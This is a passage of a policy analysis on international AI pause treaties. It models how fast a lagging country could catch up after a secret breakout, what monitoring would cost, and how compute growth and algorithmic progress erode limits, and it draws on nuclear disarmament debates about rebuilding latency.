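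Gan models this with two countries. One leads in AI, the other is six months behind, and both stop work on more capable models on the same day. Later the follower secretly resumes work while the leader does not. The follower's catch-up time is how long it then takes to reach the leader's level. This is a breakout time in which the forbidden capability is whatever the leader had when it stopped.

The follower can advance through its own research or by learning what the leader already knows, which Gan calls diffusion. With constant computing power, its own research moves it forward by the same amount each month. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it slows down as the follower gets closer and has less left to copy. On these assumptions the catch-up time is:

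T* = (1/d) × ln(1 + dG/a)

Here T* is the catch-up time in months, G is the capability gap when the leader stops, and ln is the natural logarithm. Each month, the follower's own research covers a distance a, and diffusion closes a share d (δ in Gan's notation) of the gap.

Gan takes the six-month lead and a catch-up time of about 12 months from the AI Futures Project. With the initial gap set to 1, those figures imply a monthly diffusion rate, d, of about 0.133 and a monthly contribution from the follower's own research, a, of about 0.034. At first the follower closes 17 per cent of the original gap each month, four fifths of it through diffusion. At that pace it would catch up in six months, but progress slows as the gap narrows. After six months, 31 per cent of the gap remains and the follower is closing it less than half as fast as at the start. By the end, only the follower's own research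 is still closing the gap, by about 3 per cent of its original size each month.

A follower that relies on copying needs more time than its lag suggests, because it has nothing new to copy once the leader stops.

### More chips, same gap

The gap *G* stays the same during the pause, but *a* grows. Gan assumes that a country's installed compute doubles every six months and that quadrupling compute doubles research speed, so *a* doubles every year. The formula therefore gives a catch-up time of 8.2 months after one year of the pause and 5.1 months after two. Gan's full model, which also lets compute grow and research speed up during the catch-up itself, gives 8.6 and 5.7 months.

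Doubling every six months means growing fourfold in a year, which is also how fast Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing, according to You. That is only a rough check, since it covers one company while no agreement was in force. A pause might reduce investment, because companies would no longer buy chips to train stronger models. Alternatively, demand for the permitted AI might grow enough to sustain investment.

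In this model, catch-up time shortens because the industry grows, not because it exists. If a treaty held the stock of chips constant, *a* would stay constant too, and a breakout in the third year would take as long as one in the first. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would come close to this if its council used its power to limit chip production. Customers would keep the AI services they had, but the industry could add users only as fast as that limit and more efficient software allowed.

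### When monitoring costs too much

Gan then asks how long two governments would keep paying to monitor each other. In the baseline example, each government gets a payoff of 2.5 if both keep to the pause and 1.0 if both race. If one breaks out and the other fails to respond in time, the first gets 3.2 and the second 0.6. Inspectors discover breakouts at random times, but sooner on average if the governments spend more on monitoring. If they discover a breakout in time, the other country restarts its own programme and both get the race payoff of 1.0.

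At the start of the pause, inspectors have 12 months to discover a breakout, and a 32 per cent chance of detection is enough to deter one. A government that cheats then has a 32 per cent chance of a payoff of 1.0 and a 68 per cent chance of 3.2, for an average of 2.5, which is no better than complying. As catch-up time falls, inspectors have less time to achieve the same chance of detection, so monitoring has to become more intensive and expensive. Neither government will spend more than 1.5 on it, the difference between the payoffs from cooperating and racing.

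| Month of the pause | Catch-up time | Cost of enough monitoring, per country | Worth paying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 1.01 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 | No |

The cost reaches 1.5 in month 18.9, when catch-up time has fallen to 6.9 months. Until then, both governments would willingly keep the agreement. After that, in Gan's example, they could still deter a breakout but would rather race than bear that cost.

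Gan chose the values for the national payoffs and the monitoring cost rather than estimating them, so month 18.9 is not a forecast of how long a real treaty would last. The direction of the result is better founded, because catch-up time in the model keeps falling towards zero as long as compute grows and both countries stay where they stopped. It must therefore eventually drop below whatever minimum the governments need.

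Deterrence in this sense is also weak protection. A government that broke out anyway, perhaps because it valued winning more than its rival supposed, would succeed 68 per cent of the time. Cutting that chance to 10 per cent at the start of the pause would take six times as much monitoring and cost each country about 5.2, compared with the 1.5 it gains from the agreement.

The model also assumes that merely overtaking the leader is decisive. If the follower breaks out on the first day and the leader does nothing until the pause ends after 36 months, the follower passes the leader's old level. It then has nobody to copy, and its own research is only 13 per cent as fast as the leader's would be. The leader restarts on schedule and is still first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, in month 39.6. So Gan's dates apply only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for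 instance because the follower could use it for cyberattacks before the leader recovered.

### The threat to restart

Monitoring deters a breakout only if the other country would respond to it. In the baseline, that country would respond, because racing is worth 1.0 to it and waiting only 0.6. But whether it would respond depends on how dangerous a race is. In the baseline, the chance of a catastrophe, such as a loss of control over AI, is 40 per cent if both countries race and 20 per cent if one does.

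Gan also tests the much higher risks in the AI Futures Project's scenario, where a race from the start of the pause ends in catastrophe 80 per cent of the time. At that level of risk, the leader would rather let the follower get ahead than join the race. The follower can work that out, so no amount of monitoring will deter it. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less dangerous, and after 6.1 months the leader's threat to restart becomes believable. The agreement can therefore be sustained only from then until month 10.4.

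A lower risk of catastrophe from a race doesn't make the agreement last longer either. If the risk is 28 per cent, the threat is believable from the first day, but the governments gain so little from avoiding a race that they stop paying for monitoring almost immediately. If monitoring cost half as much, they would pay until month 5.3.

### What moves the date

| Change to the baseline | Last month in which the agreement is supportable |
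|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never supportable |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has more compute and copies less (61 per cent of its initial progress, not 81) | 8.0 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never supportable |
| Both countries do the same safety research, and inspectors verify it | 25.5 |

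Cheaper monitoring helps most. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement lasts until month 31.8 of the 36-month pause, too late for a breakout to finish before the leader's scheduled restart. This gives negotiators a reason to develop verification technology before they need it.

A follower with more compute is more dangerous even if its models are still six months behind, because its own research doesn't slow down as it approaches the leader. At the start of the pause, a follower with as much compute as the leader needs 4.4 months to catch up without copying anything. By the second anniversary, it needs only 1.2 months. A country could lawfully acquire that much compute by building data centres for its customers.

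The baseline also gives the leader a fixed 12 months to complete a breakout. If compute growth shortens that time too, the agreement is supportable only until month 12.4. Gan suggests that a long agreement could require faster detection over time or schedule an earlier restart. A rule requiring inspectors to detect a breakout within a year works in the first month of the pause, but by month 12 it would let a follower finish before anyone noticed.

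### Better methods

Gan's countries stop all research on more capable models. Under a compute ceiling alone, better methods would keep bringing stronger models within the limit.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates how fast better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given capability. Ho and colleagues combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability. They used three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with one recipe at several sizes, to estimate how much capability extra computing adds when the methods stay the same. Frontier models had improved faster than their extra computing could explain, and Ho and colleagues attributed the rest to better algorithms. Their central estimate is that the computing needed for a given capability falls to a sixth of its previous level each year.

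The estimates are very uncertain, ranging from no saving to fiftyfold a year, mainly because results differ across the Llama families. The two older families imply savings of four to five times a year, and Llama 3.1 implies about twenty. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives two to six times, from a 2024 study. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates from three to sixty.

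If the compute required for a given result falls by a factor of s each year, a result that now takes 10²⁶ FLOP will take 10²⁴ after ln(100)/ln(s) years. The last column of the table below repeats the calculation for sixteen H100s, the most the draft treaty would allow outside monitored sites. They can do about 2 × 10²³ FLOP in a year.

| Saving per year | Until 10²⁴ FLOP is enough | Until sixteen H100s could do it in a year |
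|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 6.6 years | 9 years |
| Threefold | 4.2 years | 5.6 years |
| Sixfold | 2.6 years | 3.5 years |
| Sixtyfold | 1.1 years | 1.5 years |

At the sixfold rate, the treaty's ceiling would within three years permit a model as good as one trained with 10²⁶ FLOP today. A year later, someone could train it on a cluster that inspectors had no right to see. The council could keep lowering the limits, but it would have to monitor ever smaller groups of chips. Barnett thinks limits on computing would become unworkable if a single consumer graphics card were enough to train a dangerous model.

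Recent disclosures by Anthropic suggest that the compute needed to train capable models is already falling. Radar Digital reports that most of the company's 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, which Kaplan credits to rapid algorithmic progress. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic had supported 10²⁶ FLOP as a starting point for regulation in California, but has recommended 10²⁵ since June 2026. McCandlish said publicly on 4 December that a threshold of 10²⁶ alone could miss some quite capable models. The company doesn't publish exact compute totals for each model, so outsiders can't calculate the yearly reduction in training compute from these statements.

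Some of the progress doesn't need a new base model. In Kaplan's data, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's own capability index. Better reinforcement learning could therefore improve models that existed before an agreement, so limits on further training matter as well as limits on new models.

In the discussion started by backslashN, another commenter concluded that secret projects would be easier than Plan A assumes, so the plan's pause could not last as long. Plan A would also publish new methods, making them available to secret projects. Nesov replied that the danger depends on how much computing the most worrying abilities require. He guessed that methods that became available in 2026 reduce the computing needed about threefold, and that a model as good as Claude Fable 5 would still take 10²⁶ FLOP.

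More chips and better methods multiply each other's effect. Suppose a final training run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes 72 days when an agreement is signed. A year later the state has four times as many chips and needs a third of the computing, so it can train an equally good model in six days. Gan's test with compute doubling every three months gives a rough idea of the effect on an agreement. That rate is sixteenfold a year, the same as fourfold growth in chips combined with a fourfold reduction in the computing needed, and it moves the last month in which the agreement can be supported from 18.9 to 10.9.

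### Do the savings apply to smaller runs?

These calculations assume that a new method reduces the computing needed by the same factor in small and large training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found evidence against this by comparing the transformer with the LSTM, an older design for language models. The LSTM needed about eight times as much computing as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one, so the transformer's advantage grew with the size of the training run.

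An earlier study estimated that better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues could account for less than a hundredfold gain in small training runs. At the scale of 2023 models, they attribute most of the gain they could explain to the transformer and to a better balance between model size and the amount of training data.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses invented numbers to illustrate how a method can save more compute in larger runs. In the example, one method cuts the compute needed by about 10 per cent in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP and by a factor of four in a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. If future methods behave like this, the treaty's ceiling would hold for longer than 2.6 or 4.2 years. A ceiling might also slow progress by itself, since developers could no longer reach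 the scales at which some methods save much compute.

This probably weakens the calculation but doesn't overturn it. Gundlach and colleagues ran their experiments on models with at most 29 million parameters and extrapolated from there. A run at the 10²⁴ FLOP ceiling would be far larger than those experiments, so a method that works at 10²⁶ FLOP may keep much of its advantage there. They also studied only pretraining, whereas much of the recent improvement has come from reinforcement learning.

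### How far a research ban would slow progress

Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so a ban can restrict people, experiments or both. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which the speed of software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Labour includes work done by AI, and compute means the chips available for research. The formula allows a rough estimate of how long a ban would delay the day when 10²⁴ FLOP can do the work of 10²⁶:

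| Research that continues | Speed of progress | Years at sixfold savings before the ban | Years at threefold |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 100 per cent | 2.6 | 4.2 |
| All the labour, a tenth of the compute | 35 per cent | 7 | 12 |
| A tenth of the labour, all the compute | 28 per cent | 9 | 15 |
| A tenth of both | 10 per cent | 26 | 42 |

The formula suggests that banning only people or only experiments would give an agreement several more years, and banning both could give it decades, though nobody has tested the formula with cuts this deep. Tadepalli likewise concludes that the importance of experiments is a reason for rules that restrict research compute.

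The cuts to research compute and labour would both be difficult to maintain alongside a growing civilian industry. If the stock of chips grows fourfold a year and illegal research gets a constant share of it, illegal research that starts with a tenth of today's research compute would have as much as today's total in 20 months. Barnett expects a ban on human researchers to become far less effective once AI can automate research, so the labour could recover too.

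Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which published the draft treaty, and thinks governments would probably need to restrict some research to restrain AI for more than a few months. But researchers might move to countries that don't cooperate, and governments might refuse to open classified programmes to inspectors. Barnett also considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, so a ban's value depends heavily on when it begins.

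### Notice to leave

A state can also end its obligations openly by withdrawing. Many treaties require advance notice, and Finke recommends four months for an agreement that limits the computing used in training.

Finke considers a treaty member that feels threatened by a country that never signed. That country used to be far behind, but it has acquired enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and is starting to build a data centre for them. Finke estimates that construction takes four to twelve months, so members that can leave within four months can resume development by the time even a fast builder is ready. In a study Finke cites, about seven in ten of 86 international agreements require longer notice for withdrawal.

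This reasoning protects the state that wants to leave, but the states that remain need time to respond to its departure. A member with a large AI industry would not need to build a data centre. It would still have to obey the ceiling during the four months before it left, but it could install faster networks, assemble a team and run small experiments that the treaty permits. On the day it left, it could start the final run, which takes 72 days on 100,000 chips or about a week on a million. Other states would have between four and six and a half months of warning before the run finished.

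That might be enough if they acted at once. In the hypothetical case of Norland, foreign governments took a month to notice a breakout and three more to organise a response, and a formal notice would spare them the first month. But if they planned to respond by restarting their own programmes, they would have to submit their own notices almost immediately or break the treaty. As chips multiply and methods improve, the training run adds less to the warning time, until nearly all of it comes from the notice period.

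A longer notice period also has a drawback. Finke warns that states are more likely to violate an agreement that restricts their sovereignty too much, and a state that breaks out in secret gives no notice. The draft treaty's twelve-month notice period is more useful than its length suggests, because the withdrawing state must also surrender or disable its large clusters before it leaves. Without such a condition, a longer notice period would also give the state more time to prepare.

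A fixed expiry date raises a similar problem, since everyone knows from the day of signing when the agreement will end. Finke points out that developers who expect no renewal could spend the last part of the agreement preparing to expand. Without breaking any rule, they could have chips, staff and plans ready for the day it expires.

Notice clauses can also fail because of how governments read them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice of withdrawal. North Korea announced its withdrawal in March 1993 and suspended the announcement that June with one day left. In January 2003 it declared that it had to wait only the remaining day. Finke notes that the United Nations does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate. An AI treaty could close this loophole by requiring a suspended notice period to start again from the beginning.

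## Whether equal latency steadies an agreement or invites a race

If some latency would survive any agreement that a country with AI companies might sign, the agreement could collapse because each party would know that its rivals could restart. The latency could also hold the agreement together, since any party could answer a rival's restart with its own and all of them would know this. People who want to abolish nuclear weapons have argued about this problem for decades, because no treaty can erase the knowledge of how to build a bomb.

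### Factories that deter factories

The idea that equal latency steadies an agreement goes back to the 1946 plan. The international authority would have had to put its dangerous plants in some country, and it could not have defended them against that country's army. *Nuclear Weapons Reconstitution and its Discontents* (Ford 2010), a study by a former American nonproliferation official, describes the panel's answer, which was to spread the plants among the leading powers. If one government seized the plants on its territory, the others could seize theirs and make bombs too, so no government would gain much by going first.

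The American writer Jonathan Schell turned this into a plan for abolishing nuclear weapons in *The Abolition* (1984), which Ford quotes at length. Countries would destroy their weapons, but the treaty would let them keep an agreed level of readiness to build new ones. Schell wrote that "factory would deter factory, blueprint would deter blueprint, equation would deter equation", because a government that broke the treaty and rearmed would soon face rebuilt arsenals elsewhere and be back in the balance of terror.

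It was unclear whether a country could rebuild its weapons fast enough. In October 1984 a reader wrote to The New York Review of Books that Schell hoped countries could rearm in about a month. Lord Zuckerman, a former scientific adviser to the British government who had reviewed Schell's book, replied that this was impossible for a country that had got rid of all its weapons.

Michael Mazarr, who edited a 1997 book on "virtual nuclear arsenals", would have dismantled nuclear weapons less completely. Governments would keep warheads, missiles and guidance systems in pieces, and could assemble a few dozen weapons within days or weeks. That largely answers Zuckerman's objection, but only by leaving everyone with much more latency.

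Schell later put less weight on readiness to rearm. In *Reaching Zero*, a 2010 essay in The Nation, he still thought that other countries could respond to a cheater by building nuclear weapons too, but he expected their conventional forces to be enough and saw no need for elaborate rearmament schemes.

### The race to rearm

Thomas Schelling, an economist who helped create the theory of nuclear deterrence, started from the same facts and reached the opposite conclusion. In *A world without nuclear weapons?*, Schelling (2009) describes a country's nuclear capability as a schedule of how many weapons it could produce by what date. He compares this to Switzerland, which doesn't really have an army but could have one tomorrow. Abolition would therefore leave every former nuclear power with a schedule that starts at zero weapons and rises at its own rate.

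If a major war threatens in Schelling's scenario, each government has to assume that the others will start rebuilding weapons, so it starts too. Whoever finishes first can bomb the others' laboratories and stores while it goes on building. It can also demand that they stop and let its inspectors in, or attack their leaders and call for surrender. All of this would count as self-defence. Governments would foresee it and keep target lists and plans for rebuilding ready at all times. "It would be a nervous world," Schelling concluded. He complained that hardly anyone had questioned the goal of total disarmament, and named the political scientist Charles Glaser as one of the few who had.

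Ford compares this race to the summer of 1914. Germany's war plan depended on striking before Russia's larger army was ready, so a decision to mobilise was practically a decision to go to war. He also quotes Kenneth Waltz, a political scientist who thought only finished weapons deter. Waltz imagined an aggressor that seizes Hamburg before its enemies have rebuilt their weapons, then dares them to start a nuclear war to get the city back.

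Mazarr replied that governments were very unlikely to adopt plans to fire weapons as soon as they had reassembled them. Ford sees little reason to trust a government's plans on this once it is losing a war. Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear command, argued that the first weapons each side rebuilt would stabilize the rest of the race. Ford answers that if so, ready weapons are safer than dismantled ones, and dismantling them would be foolish.

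A better reply is that a few bombs might not be worth much. Bollfrass (2009), in *Freezer Burn, Part II*, points out that the American Civil War ended when the Confederacy's armies faced certain defeat, not when it lost Atlanta and Richmond. Small numbers of nuclear weapons can destroy cities but are poor at defeating armies. He thinks governments that had agreed to disarm would understand this and would have arranged a conventional response to cheating. But a government can give in before its army is beaten, and historians still dispute how much the two atomic bombs contributed to Japan's surrender in 1945.

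Both camps accept that the knowledge is permanent. They disagree about four other things:

| Question | If rebuilding deters | If rebuilding starts a race |
|---|---|---|
| How equal are breakout times? | Close enough that nobody has a long monopoly | Somebody still finishes first |
| What is a short lead worth? | Little, because others soon match it | Enough to coerce or disarm the others |
| Do the means of rebuilding survive? | Yes, if governments protect them well | No, because the winner attacks them |
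| How soon do others notice a restart? | In time to rebuild | They suspect one before they see it |

No group of rivals has ever disarmed together, so the nuclear evidence is thin. The closest case is India and Pakistan. Ford recounts that in 1993 the director of the CIA said each could assemble nuclear weapons within a very short time. India tested bombs in May 1998, and Pakistan followed 17 days later. Pakistan's quick response supports Schell, since India got no useful monopoly. But Pakistan's ability to respond had not stopped India from testing. India was also thinking about China and its own standing, and Ford notes that a rival's ability to rebuild will hardly deter a government that wants weapons for such reasons.

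### What changes with AI

Schell's argument assumes that if two countries both have nuclear weapons, neither can use them without inviting its own destruction. But two countries that both had a forbidden AI model could still use it for science, business and weapons design, and each might lose control of it. A government that broke out of the agreement for economic growth would keep most of its gain even if its rival caught up.

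The threat to restart is also more dangerous for the country that makes it. Ford reports a similar doubt from the defence analyst Peter Wilson, who wondered which American president would resume making bombs if doing so set off proliferation around the world. Gan finds the same problem in AI, since a leader that thinks a race is likely to end in catastrophe would rather fall behind than join it. Shared latency is therefore probably a weaker deterrent for AI than Schell thought it was for nuclear weapons.

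### How much a few months are worth

Daley argues that a US–China agreement on monitoring depends on whether either government expects a small lead to last. If neither does, both gain from warning of what the other is doing. But a leading government that expects its advantage to become permanent has no reason to join, because warning would help its rival respond.

In the Perry World House collection, the political scientist James Fearon argues that even artificial general intelligence would not let a state safely attack a well-prepared nuclear rival. The attacker would have to destroy practically all of the rival's weapons at once, without rehearsing against the real target, while the defender used decoys and moved its forces unpredictably. If he is right, the United States or China could be months behind in AI and still be safe from invasion.

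Leaders may not believe it, though. Karl Mueller argues in the same collection that stability depends on what leaders expect AI to do. A government that wrongly thought its rival was about to gain a disarming capability might attack to prevent it.

Nobody has direct evidence about how much a lead in very advanced AI would matter, because no state has had the kind of lead these arguments assume. The AI Futures Project forecasts that superintelligence would follow two months after AI that outperforms top experts. A three-month lead could be decisive if that forecast is right, but if the step takes five years, a rival three months behind would have plenty of time to catch up.

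### Whether the means to restart would survive

Schell insisted that a country's ability to rearm had to survive a surprise attack. Two scientists whom Ford cites, Sidney Drell and Raymond Jeanloz, thought governments could protect that ability with underground tunnels. Ford objects that the whole chain has to survive, including the assembly plants, the stores, the missiles and the communications between them. An enemy has to find and destroy a submarine or its missile to eliminate that missile, but can make a stored missile useless by destroying its warhead, its factory or the road between them.

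AI is easier to protect in one respect, because a government can hide copies of a model's weights in many places at almost no cost. Chips are much harder to hide, because a large data centre uses so much electricity. Schelling expected that in a disarmed world, intelligence services would make it their top priority to find the facilities other countries could use to rebuild their weapons. A treaty that required governments to declare their data centres would give those services the locations.

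Splitting the chips between many sites would make them harder to destroy, but would also slow a restart if the links between sites were poor, as in the example of Norland. Plan A instead deliberately puts data centres where a rival can bomb them, so it relies mainly on each side's ability to stop the other. Only its stored chips resemble Schell's scheme, because countries could bring them back into use after an attack.

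A government might be able to delay a rival's restart without using bombs. Mueller lists cyberattacks, sabotage and assassination among the ways to attack an AI programme, and points out that the victim might not know whom to blame. The attacker could therefore have little fear of retaliation. Public evidence does not show how long such attacks would delay a large training programme, or how quickly its operators could repair the damage.

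### Noticing a restart, and imagining one

Schelling thought he could hide enough plutonium for a bomb in the freezer compartment of his refrigerator. A large AI restart would be harder to hide, especially if customers lost their service. But Daley warns that inspectors have provided "information, not a warning" if they discover a forbidden run only after the developer has trained and copied the model.

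Governments may also prefer to overlook violations. Ford cites the weapons inspector David Kay, who described how Allied inspectors ignored evidence that Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles. Kay thought leaders overlook a violation when admitting it would force them into painful choices. Under an AI agreement, admitting a breakout could mean restarting a dangerous race.

The opposite mistake is to see a breakout that isn't happening. A company that moves chips from customers to internal work may be doing safety research or preparing to train a forbidden model. Sarah Kreps argues in the Perry World House collection that the long period of uncertainty before artificial general intelligence is the main danger, because rivals can easily misjudge each other. Nobody knows how often monitors of an AI treaty would raise false alarms, since no such treaty exists.

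### Two states with similar industries

Suppose Norland has a rival, Sudland, with an equally large and skilled AI industry, so both have the same breakout time. Norland breaks out in secret. Sudland takes one month to notice and two more to decide to restart and then begin. Neither country attacks the other or copies its work.

| Breakout time of each | Norland's progress when Sudland restarts | Norland finishes | Sudland finishes |
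|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | A quarter done | Month 12 | Month 15 |
| 6 months | Half done | Month 6 | Month 9 |
| 3 months | Just finished | Month 3 | Month 6 |
| 1 month | Finished two months earlier | Month 1 | Month 4 |

Norland's lead is three months in every row. When breakout times are equal, the cheat's lead equals the delay before its rival restarts. Longer breakout times don't shorten the lead, but they give Sudland time to stop Norland by other means, such as sanctions or sabotage. It has nine months for this in the top row and none in the bottom two.

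Equal latency thus gives Sudland a response that it can carry out. If a three-month lead is worth little, the threat of that response may be enough to deter Norland. If a short lead is decisive, Sudland has to restart sooner, which it can do only by acting on weaker evidence. A government that restarts at the first rumour might cut its rival's lead to a few weeks, but it would also start a race whenever the rumour was false.

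Both countries would also want to shorten their restart times. Waltz expected countries with virtual arsenals to worry constantly about falling behind in how fast they could rebuild. AI companies might do much of the work of reducing restart times without a government order, because faster networks and software that moves chips between jobs also help them serve customers.

The two countries also might not stay equal. Reppy and Kelleher (2017), in *Stability at Low Nuclear Numbers*, argue that a lasting arrangement has to correct itself after a disturbance. They compare a rigid balance to an early model of economic growth in which any departure from the right proportions sent the economy into a spiral. A balance in AI models might correct itself fairly well, since a country that falls behind can download open weights or use distillation. A balance in chips probably would not, because a country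 with more customers earns more money and can buy more chips. An agreement would need to adjust each side's limits over time, and somebody would have to judge when chips, staff and models added up to equal breakout times.

Gan finds that no pause is supportable when the follower has as much compute as the leader, which is a reason to worry about pauses between well-matched rivals. The two sides are not quite equal in this case, though, because the follower's models still start behind.

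Schelling suggested that the parties to a disarmament treaty might calm the race in a crisis by making a "rearmament agreement", under which they would all build small arsenals while the treaty's inspectors stayed in place. The parties to an AI agreement could plan in advance to do something similar if it broke down, raising the compute ceiling together, in steps, while continuing to inspect each other. A government that only feared being left behind would then have less reason to restart first, though the plan would not satisfy one that wanted to win.

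### A maker and a user

Now suppose that one country makes frontier models and could build the forbidden one in six months. The other uses only foreign models and would need 30 months, roughly as long as xAI took to nearly catch up with the leaders. Each again needs three months to notice the other's breakout and begin to respond.

If the maker cheats, it finishes in month 6 and the user finishes in month 33, so the maker has the model to itself for 27 months. If the user cheats, the maker restarts in month 3 and finishes in month 9, still 21 months before the user. The user therefore has little to gain from cheating, and it can't deter the maker by threatening to cheat too.

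The maker might still comply because it fears an accident or a race with another maker, or because it values trade. A user can have leverage if it supplies something the maker needs, as the Netherlands does with chip-making machines. But an embargo would probably come too late to stop a six-month breakout.

A country that only uses AI could also look for protection to a friendly country that makes it. Ford reports that Drell and Jeanloz thought countries unable to rebuild nuclear weapons could rely on allies that were able to. Waltz thought nobody would believe such a promise, since many people had doubted America's promises to its allies even when it had thousands of warheads. With AI, the ally would have to restart a race for another country's sake, and that race might endanger its own people.

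The exposed country has its own temptation to cheat. In 1946 the only plants that had made material for bombs were in the United States. The panel recognised that other nations would have to trust in America's peaceful intentions or build secret programmes of their own, as Ford describes, and it proposed to spread the plants around for that reason. A country that only uses AI could reduce its exposure by building latency, as Ward-Jackson and McBride want Europe to do. Alternatively, an agreement could limit the maker's chips and models:

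| | Maker's breakout time | User's breakout time | Maker's lead if it cheats | Time left to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No change** | 6 months | 30 months | 27 months | 3 months |
| **User builds latency** | 6 months | 12 months | 9 months | 3 months |
| **Agreement slows the maker** | 24 months | 30 months | 9 months | 21 months |

Slowing the maker and letting the user build latency both cut the maker's lead to nine months, but slowing the maker also leaves 21 months to stop a breakout instead of three. If the user builds latency, other countries may feel threatened and do the same. Ford cites a nuclear analyst who called this process "wildfire" proliferation.

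Limits on the maker are therefore safer but harder to negotiate, because the maker would give up far more than the user. By Daley's reasoning, a maker that expected its lead to last would reject even monitoring.
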